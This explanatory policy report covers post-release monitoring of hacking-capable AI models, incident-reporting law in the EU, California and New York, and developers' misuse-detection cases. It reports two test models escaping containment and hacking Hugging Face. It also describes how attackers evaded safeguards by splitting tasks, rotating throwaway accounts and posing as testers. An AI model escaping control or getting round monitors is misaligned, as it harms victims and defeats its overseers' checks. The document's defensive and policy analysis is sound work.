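# How public authorities monitor a released AI model that can hack, and how security concerns are raised and resolved

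## What there is to monitor once a model is released

A cyber-capable AI model is one that can find or exploit software flaws well enough to matter to attackers and defenders. By 2026 the best models did this as well as or better than most human experts. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, drew wide attention that April when its US developer, Anthropic, withheld it from the general public. Once people outside the developer can use such a model, governments want to know who they are, what they use it for and what harm results, and finding this out is called post-release monitoring. Private companies hold most of the evidence, and which company holds it depends on how the model reached its users.

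A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. An attacker can use a model that finds zero-days to break into other people's machines. The model can often also write the exploit, which is the code that uses the flaw to break in. A defender can use the same model to find the flaw first and get it fixed. These two uses look almost identical until somebody reports the flaw or exploits it.

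In July 2026, for example, Adam Kues, a researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to audit a clean copy of the source code for WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites. He adapted a prompt first written for hard mathematics problems and told the model not to look up change logs or compare patches online, according to CyberInsider's *AI helped uncover WordPress wp2shell RCE now exploited in attacks*. After about ten hours he had two bugs. One let a request skip the login check, and the other let the sender insert commands into the site's database. Together they gave an anonymous visitor control of the site. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* notes that the flaw was in WordPress itself, not an add-on, so even a default installation was open to attack. Kues reported the flaw to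 WordPress. His firm thought brokers who trade in exploits might have paid $500,000 for it.

WordPress released fixed versions on July 17. It also forced automatic updates on affected sites, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what changed. Searchlight Cyber saw public attack code within hours and real attacks in less than two days. Another security firm, watchTowr, recreated the critical bug within minutes. The Next Web's *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress flaws, and AI found the way in* reports that watchTowr's decoy servers then logged tens of thousands of attack attempts and more than 100 hidden administrator accounts.

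### Testing and monitoring

Pre-release testing measures what a model can do. Farrell's *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes one exercise, a simulated attack on a corporate network that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) divides into 32 steps. The more steps a model completes, the more capable it is.

Testers also try to get past the safeguards, such as safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Tests can show that a classifier stops the jailbreaks the testers thought of, but after release many people start looking for others.

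That is one reason why a good test result is not conclusive. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives another, which is that users connect models to other tools, and the combination can do things that nobody predicted from the model alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature and says that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Medicine has the same problem. Drugs go through trials before approval, but the US Food and Drug Administration keeps collecting reports from doctors afterwards and can add a warning or withdraw the drug.

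Stein and colleagues sort post-release information into three kinds, which correspond roughly to the questions a government would ask about a cyber-capable model:

- **Who has it?** Integration and usage information covers where companies offer the model, which applications build on it, and how much use it gets by sector or region.
- **What do they use it for?** Application usage information comes from logs of what people ask and which tools the model operates.
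- **What has gone wrong?** Impact and incident information covers harms and near-misses.

Their main argument is that governments should link these kinds of information, and the WordPress attacks illustrate why. The Next Web reports that AI helped attackers build an exploit for the flaw, which is plausible, but its evidence comes from defenders who found the bug easy to reproduce with AI. A decoy server records what an attacker sends, but an exploit doesn't reliably show which person or model wrote it. To find out whether a model helped, an investigator would have to compare the attack with the usage logs of whichever company ran that model. GPT-5.6's role in finding the flaw is public because Kues chose to write about it.

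### Forms of release

A developer can keep a model private, publish its files for anyone to use, or choose something in between. That choice largely determines who can monitor the model's use and who can stop it.

| Form of release | Who holds the usage records | Who could withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | The developer |
| Restricted access: named, vetted organisations only | The developer, and each organisation for its own staff | The developer, for one organisation or all |
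| Public access through the developer's servers | The developer, unless a customer has other terms | The developer |
| Cloud resale | The cloud company, the developer or the customer, depending on the terms | The cloud company, on its own account or at the developer's request |
| Open weights | Whoever runs each copy | Nobody, once people have downloaded it |

Internal use is simple to describe and the hardest form for an outsider to see, since no customer exists who might notice anything. Restricted access gives a short list of users, so the question of who has the model nearly answers itself. Anthropic uses several forms at once. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Mythos 5.2 goes only to approved partners, while anyone can use Fable 5.2 through the company's own applications or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. ("Covered Model" is Anthropic's own label. The US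 government has a similar one, "covered frontier model", which under Executive Order 14409 means a model whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.)

Monitoring is more complicated when a cloud company resells a model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' models through Bedrock, and its rules on records changed twice in 2026. In April, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* promised that the service stored no prompts or answers, and that developers received at most anonymised statistics from its classifiers. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the condition that Bedrock customers let Anthropic receive their traffic, keep it for 30 days and have its staff review it. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) collected the objections. Hospitals had a contract covering patient data with AWS but not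 with Anthropic. European firms worried that US legal requests could now reach their data. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between customer and developer.

By November the arrangement had changed again. A later version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, on its European documentation site, states that AWS keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, that AWS staff may review whatever a classifier flags, and that none of it goes to the developer, Anthropic. An authority looking for records of the same model on the same cloud would therefore have gone to Anthropic in June and to Amazon in November.

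For some customers it would now have to go elsewhere. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company keeps records because the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and then discards it will miss the pattern. A thief with a stolen company password, for example, may send requests that each look ordinary. But banks and other regulated firms found it difficult to use a model whose developer stored their data. Under the scheme that Anthropic announced in September 2026, they can hold the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still scan the traffic, and the alerts go to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer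 must now staff the alert queue. It also notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how long a stretch of traffic the systems scan, which matters if an attacker spaces the work out. In November, Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported that business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

While the scheme rolls out, eligible customers are temporarily exempt from storage altogether. On Bedrock, this exemption runs to the end of December 2026. The classifiers still check these customers' requests as they arrive, but if a misuse pattern emerges only later, neither Anthropic nor Amazon will have a stored record of their traffic to review.

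Withdrawal of a model follows a different path from the records. On June 12, three days after launch, Anthropic asked AWS to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user. It cited a US export-control directive, a Commerce Department order that requires a licence before a technology reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. The government dealt with Anthropic, which in turn dealt with AWS. AWS can also act alone against a customer who breaks its terms.

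None of that works for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. A developer that hosts its model can limit how fast people use it, investigate abuse, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer can do none of this for downloaded copies. Many users of open-weight models rent a cloud company's machines, though, and Stein and colleagues note that this company still receives usage data. It receives none from people who run the model on their own hardware. Developers can also put a watermark in the weights so that others can recognise copies, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that it can be defeated with some effort. The same framework recommends staged release, in which access widens step by step, because the last step is irreversible.

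Open weights do make testing easier, since an authority needs nobody's permission to examine a model it can download.

### How an authority learns anything

The developer is the obvious source of information, and it may report because the law requires it to or because it has agreed to. The EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, meaning harm or disruption linked to a model, and a California statute requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. Stein and colleagues argue that voluntary sharing depends on goodwill and can give officials a skewed picture of the industry, while compulsory requests work only if officials know enough to ask for the right data. In either case, privacy and trade secrets limit what a company will hand over.

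An authority can run its own tests before and after release, and may discover that a new jailbreak works, but the tests won't show whether anyone has used it. Intelligence agencies can sometimes see that, because they watch hostile hacking groups directly. Victims can describe a break-in in detail but seldom know what tools the attackers used. Outside researchers such as Kues find flaws and jailbreaks and usually publish them, though they work mostly from public information. Employees may know about an incident that their company decided not to report. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the California statute protects employees who come forward.

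*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes pooling several of these sources through adverse-event reporting, in which developers and users report incidents to one place, as happens with medical complications and equipment failures. Government would then depend less on what any single company chooses to disclose. Someone would have to sort the reliable reports from the rest. Stein and colleagues add that a collection of misuse reports could teach future attackers how to misuse a model, so officials would have to be careful about whom they share it with.

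### The public bodies

**CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. The department made it industry's main point of contact in government and told it to work through voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* adds that they also cover assessments after release. CAISI cannot force developers to hand over models, and it cannot fine them or order a withdrawal. The June directive relied on export control, a power that belongs to the Department of Commerce.

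By October 2026 the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*), and CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still rests on voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of the agency's senior officials would move to the White House, after what a White House official described as coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

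The **National Security Agency (NSA)** gathers foreign communications intelligence and protects the US government's classified and military networks. It can learn things about a foreign group's methods that no developer would know, but it does not regulate AI companies. The **Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)** is its civilian counterpart for defense. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to patch a flaw, and a 2022 law directs it to write rules under which operators of critical infrastructure must report serious intrusions. These powers apply to the owners of vulnerable systems but not to the developer of the model that found the flaw.

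**UK AISI** is part of Britain's science and technology ministry. Farrell credits it with unusual speed and with unusual expertise, which the ministry secured partly by paying technical staff double the normal civil-service salary. He also points out that it relies entirely on developers' goodwill.

**The AI Office**, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It is the only body here with direct legal power over those providers. The Commission can require access to a model to evaluate it, and since August 2, 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. But a provider does not need the Commission's approval before it puts a model on the market. Farrell wants the EU to require that approval.

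**ENISA**, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, advises governments and helps them coordinate, but it cannot fine an AI provider. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to tell ENISA and national response teams about vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. These reports come from the maker of the flawed software, who will seldom know whether the attacker used an AI model.

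## The first duties to report incidents, 2023 to early 2026

In the United States, reporting to the government began as a voluntary commitment. On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised at the White House to test their models before release, give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities in them, and share information about AI risks, including attempts to get around safeguards, with governments and each other. But the commitments set no deadline for sharing this information and named no office to receive it, and no law required companies to report jailbreaks.

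Three months later, on October 30, 2023, President Biden made some reporting compulsory by signing Executive Order 14110. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. It covered "dual-use foundation models", a category whose definition mentioned automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better test, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a level that no model was known to have reached in 2023. Developers had to tell the department what they were training, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

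All of these requirements concerned building and testing, so the order did not oblige a developer to report that a customer had used a released model to break into a computer system. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. California and New York later adopted the order's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in their own laws.

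### Europe: Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The EU imposed its duty by statute, in Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". In practice, these are a small number of companies with the most advanced models. The Act presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's FAQ, but enforcement began only a year later. Providers of models already on the market before the duty applied have until August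 2, 2027 to comply.

The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the outcomes that make an incident serious:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list sets no minimum number of victims and no minimum sum of money.

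The Article 55 duty to report incidents "without undue delay" is open to interpretation. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets deadlines in days. Companies sign the Code voluntarily, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Providers that do not sign must still report under Article 55, but they have no fixed deadline.

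Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory must monitor a model from the day it goes on the market until its retirement. It has to gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. If the company builds its own products on the model, it must monitor the model inside those products too. The chapter gives eleven methods as examples. For a cyber-capable model, the most useful are probably these:

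- watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for patterns of use;
- logging prompts and answers in a form that protects privacy;
- collecting information about breaches of the model's terms of use and what came of them;
- reading the hidden chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers and that outsiders often cannot see.

A signatory must take the examples into account but need not use every one, so two companies could keep quite different records and both comply.

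The chapter sets firmer rules for outside testers. A signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. It must also give them free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so they can measure what an attacker could do after a successful jailbreak. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it can normally delay their findings by at most 30 business days. It need not give this access for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed.

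When something does go wrong, the deadline depends on the harm:

| Harm to which the model contributed | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

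The reporting period begins when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model contributed directly or indirectly to the harm, which may be long after the harm itself. The first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its role. It must also describe the company's response and what it recommends that the authorities do. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The final report adds a root-cause analysis that covers the model's inputs and any safeguards that failed. The company must keep its records for at least five years. On November 4, 2025, the Commission issued a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.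 Submitting the form is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches is a little odd because the Act's list of serious outcomes doesn't include them. If an attacker uses a model to copy a company's confidential files but damages nothing, the Code's deadline covers that breach. But the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own, so a signatory could argue that no "serious incident" took place. Official guidance could settle this, but the draft that the European Commission (2025) published that September interprets serious incidents only for what the Act calls high-risk AI systems, and it expressly excludes the Article 55 duty.

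The Code does not require an incident report for a near miss, which it defines as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. The AI Office may still learn of one through the Model Report, which every signatory files to justify its decision to release the model. If a near miss seriously weakens that justification, the signatory must revise the report and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of completing it. The Code allows a "reasonable" time for the revision itself, so the office might read about a foiled attack weeks afterwards.

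### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one on September 29, 2025. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any used for later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

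New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copied California's main definitions almost word for word. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

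In both states, a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
- a loss of control over the model causes death or injury;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

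"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and the model must contribute materially to it. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

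The two laws differ more in their procedures:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred |
| If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | The same |
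| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First annual summary | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these penalties apply only to large ones. In both states, only the attorney general can bring a case. New York's lawmakers also postponed the start of their act to January 1, 2027; an earlier text had set it at 90 days after the act became law.

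The required report is much shorter than the European one. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither state requires a root-cause analysis or follow-up reports, although New York's office may write rules that require more information after an incident. New York also requires large developers to file a statement naming their owners and three contact people, and to pay the office's running costs. Both states require large developers to submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

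Members of the public can also report incidents. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's emergency office (Cal OES), links to a confidential portal for these reports. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

Hardly anyone outside government will see these reports, because both states exempt them from public-records law. California's lawmakers justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but CalMatters (2025) notes that even they may get a version that omits whatever the company calls a trade secret. California gives employees' reports the same confidentiality and protects the employees from retaliation.

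Either state can also let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is roughly as strict or stricter. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report when they send it to the federal government.

### A stolen account and a hospital

Suppose that in March 2027, when all three sets of rules apply, a thief gets the password to a company's account with a large American developer that has signed the Code. He uses the developer's model to find a flaw in a European hospital's network and write the exploit, and he directs each step himself. The network goes down, and staff divert ambulances and postpone operations for four days, until they restore the systems from backups. The hospital loses $80 million. On March 10 the developer's investigators match the attack to the stolen account's logs.

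In the EU, the developer must report the incident to the AI Office and, where applicable, the national authority. If the disruption was "serious and irreversible", the report is due by March 12. A hospital network is very likely critical infrastructure, but this one was running again after four days, so the developer could reasonably argue that the disruption was reversible. The five-day deadline for cyberattacks has no such condition, so March 15 is the more likely date. The death of a patient in a diverted ambulance would also trigger the ten-day deadline, but the five-day one would expire first.

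In California, the developer probably doesn't have to report the incident. The thief stole an account but not the model's weights. Nobody lost control of the model, which followed the thief's instructions, and the thief rather than the model deceived the developer. The remaining category is catastrophic risk, but $80 million is far below the $1 billion threshold. Even if 60 patients had died, the developer's lawyers could still argue that the thief provided meaningful human supervision of the cyberattack. The 24-hour rule creates no separate duty, since it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

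New York requires reports within 72 hours, but only for events that meet the same definition. The bill that its legislature first passed, in June 2025, also counted unauthorized use of a model if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass harm. A stolen account might have qualified, but the final version dropped that wording. The result would be the same if the hospital were in Albany or Sacramento, because neither state's definition depends on where the victims are.

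Changing the facts moves the dates:

| What happens | EU, for a signatory of the Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief directs the model, and the network recovers | March 15 | No report | No report |
| The same, but the damage to the network is irreversible | March 12 | No report | No report |
| The same as the first case, but one patient dies | March 15 | No report | No report |
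| The model attacks without supervision, and more than 50 people die | March 15 at the latest | March 25 | March 13 |
| Hospital staff stop the attack before it gets in | No incident report, perhaps a revised Model Report | No report | No report |

All these dates depend on the developer finding out. Some business customers can now keep their own usage records and receive the misuse alerts. If the victim of the password theft were one of them, the developer might not connect its model to the attack for weeks. The Code requires a signatory to tell its customers where they can report an incident, but it can't require the customers to check their alerts. If the thief ran an open-weight model on their own machine, no company would have logs to check. The hospital would report the break-in under separate cybersecurity and privacy laws, probably without knowing that a model was involved.

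### The dispute over narrow definitions

Cost is one argument for a high bar. SB 53's findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft describes a revenue threshold, then $100 million, as a way to spare startups. Another argument is noise, because people try to misuse popular models all the time, and an emergency office that received a report of every attempt could easily miss a serious one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists how to sort incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Companies also worry about trade secrets, since an honest account of a failed safeguard shows how the safeguard works.

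Only the noise argument supports a narrow definition, though. The revenue threshold already limits what small companies have to do, and the exemption from public-records law protects trade secrets no matter how many events are reportable. There are also other ways to reduce noise. For example, the European Code lets a company combine similar incidents in one report and give less detail about milder ones.

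The argument against this threshold is that reports would come too late to serve as a warning. SB 53's findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI after deployment and to warn the government when dangerous capabilities emerge, but a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion mostly catches disasters that the government would hear about anyway. A report would still add something by identifying the model's role. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls the threshold an exceptionally high bar for a cheap and basic requirement. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that nobody knows what a report will lead to. The statute tells the emergency office to review reports and lets it pass them on, but gives it no power to order a developer to fix anything.

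In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. California's new AI safety law did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. LawAI analyzed the law's definition of a reportable incident and reached nearly the same conclusion. The attack did not fit the categories that require death, injury or catastrophic harm. It might have fit the category about deceiving the developer, but each of that category's conditions was open to dispute.

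OpenAI and outside investigators disclosed the attack anyway. That somewhat weakens the case for compulsion, but only for companies that choose to be open. Yet The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI itself urged California in August to strengthen the statute. On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight on November 18. Singer, Bateman and colleagues, who regard SB 53 as a critical first step, also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

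### Filings so far

Few figures are available to judge these laws by. The first annual summary from California's emergency office is due on January 1, 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the official entry for that summary, lists nothing filed yet. The summary will contain only anonymized totals and omit anything that would reveal trade secrets or endanger security. New York's first summary is due a year later. The European Code does not commit the AI Office to publishing how many incident reports it receives. If California's first total is zero, readers will not be able to tell whether no incidents occurred in 2026 or whether incidents occurred but, like the attack on Hugging Face, fell outside the definition.

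## How developers detect misuse, and what they told governments in 2025 and early 2026

Few official figures exist, so most of the public record of AI-assisted hacking in 2025 and early 2026 comes from the companies whose models the hackers used. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat-intelligence reports describing spies, thieves and fraudsters their investigators found among their users. Governments relied heavily on the same investigators, because usually only the developer can see what a hacker typed into a hosted model.

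### From a request to a referral

Developers can start monitoring an account before the customer sends a prompt. In October 2024, a North Korean group known for fake job offers that carry malware opened four accounts with Anthropic. The group used internet addresses that security researchers had already linked to North Korea. Automated systems banned two accounts immediately, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt, according to Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report*.

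The model may refuse a harmful request, or a safety classifier may block it. These defences work best when a request is openly malicious, but many are not. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that may be innocent or malicious depending on context. After ChatGPT refused direct requests from a Russian-speaking malware developer, the developer asked for harmless-looking components instead and probably assembled them elsewhere.

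For this reason OpenAI also looks at how accounts behave over time. The malware author returned to the same code over several conversations, which suggested steady development. In another case, many Korean-language accounts were active in the same narrow time windows, each used for a different kind of software.

A hacker who expects this can spread the work across many accounts. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes one who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to some malware, and then abandoned the account. OpenAI's large-scale abuse detection found the accounts anyway, presumably by connecting them through something other than the name or email address.

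Stored conversations allow threat hunting, a slower kind of search in which an investigator starts with a suspicion instead of an alarm and looks for evidence in past activity. Anthropic found two of its most serious cases of 2025 this way, then built automated detection for the same behaviour. Clio, an automated tool that analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy, led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking malware author. Samples of that malware had appeared on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, within two hours of Claude writing the code, so even a same-day review might have been too late to stop it from spreading.

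Once investigators are confident, they ban the accounts. A ban is quick, but it doesn't always last. OpenAI believes that a Philippine marketing firm running a political influence campaign tried several times to come back. The developer can also warn victims, other companies and the authorities. It usually sends them indicators of compromise, traces such as the attackers' internet addresses or tools, which they can search for in their own systems.

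### Why a single alarm means little

Suppose that a model receives 10 million requests a day and that 100 of them are malicious. A classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will raise 95 true alarms and 99,999 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 99,999) ≈ 0.095%

or about one in 1,050. If checking an alarm takes one minute, the company needs more than 200 people working eight-hour days to get through them. The classifier isn't bad. Malicious requests are just so rare that even a small error rate on ordinary ones swamps them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, a hundred times lower, about one alarm in 12 would be real.

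A regulator receiving these alarms one by one would learn almost nothing about any particular user. Grouping them by account helps a lot. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 500,000 accounts that send 20 each, and the malicious ones all come from five accounts. Each malicious account will set off about 19 alarms a day, while an innocent account will average one every five days. If the company investigates only accounts with at least five alarms in a day, it will almost certainly find all five malicious accounts and, on average, investigate fewer than one innocent account.

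That calculation is too generous because false alarms don't fall on innocent accounts at random. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, make suspicious requests all day and will exceed any threshold that an attacker exceeds. A hacker can spread requests across throwaway accounts to keep each one below the threshold, and will set off fewer alarms by splitting an attack into innocent-looking tasks. Investigators therefore also need evidence from outside the conversations.

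Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, describes one case of misuse. Someone used Google's Gemini model to look for email addresses and account credentials, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Google's investigators later saw phishing attempts against the same accounts, with a focus on Ukraine and the defence sector. The searches alone could have come from a recruiter or a journalist, but together with the phishing they were good grounds for disabling the attacker's assets.

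### The published cases

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including scams and political influence campaigns as well as hacking. It found no evidence that its models had given the hackers in its October report new offensive capabilities. It disabled the accounts of the Russian- and Korean-language groups and sent indicators to partners. OpenAI's next report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, dealt mostly with scams and influence campaigns.

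Anthropic published more about hacking. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table includes two of these and the main cases from 2025.

| Case | How Anthropic found it | Time | Targets | Who was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion (August 2025) | Threat hunting | Delay not disclosed | At least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals and emergency services | Partners and authorities |
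| Suspected Chinese state campaign in Vietnam (August 2025) | Threat hunting | The campaign lasted nine months | Telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural systems | Authorities |
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage (November 2025) | The sustained activity triggered detection | Within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity | About 30 organisations, a handful of them breached | Authorities, industry partners and affected organisations |
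| Russian espionage (September 2026) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Authorities and industry partners, where appropriate |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two university students (September 2026) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | About 50 organisations | Authorities and industry partners, where appropriate |

Anthropic mentions only "key partners" as recipients of indicators from the extortion case, but Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) says authorities also received them.

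These cases can't show how much misuse developers catch. Anthropic chose the ones in its 2026 report because they were notable or new, and nobody can count the operations that went undetected. The delays range from two weeks to as much as nine months.

Each developer sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. Hackers may use different models at different stages, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). Publishing findings sometimes helps developers connect the parts. After Anthropic exposed an influence campaign in 2025, OpenAI recognised the people behind it as a group it had banned the year before.

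### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They had also divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate, so checks on single requests were of little use. Anthropic detected them through their sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second.

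Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities, which it did not name. The public learned of the campaign on November 13, about two months after the detection. No American AI law required Anthropic to report the campaign. California's SB 53 was not yet in force and would probably not have covered it.

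Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and called the attack the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention. Many security experts were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise and described only off-the-shelf techniques, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had stepped in. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

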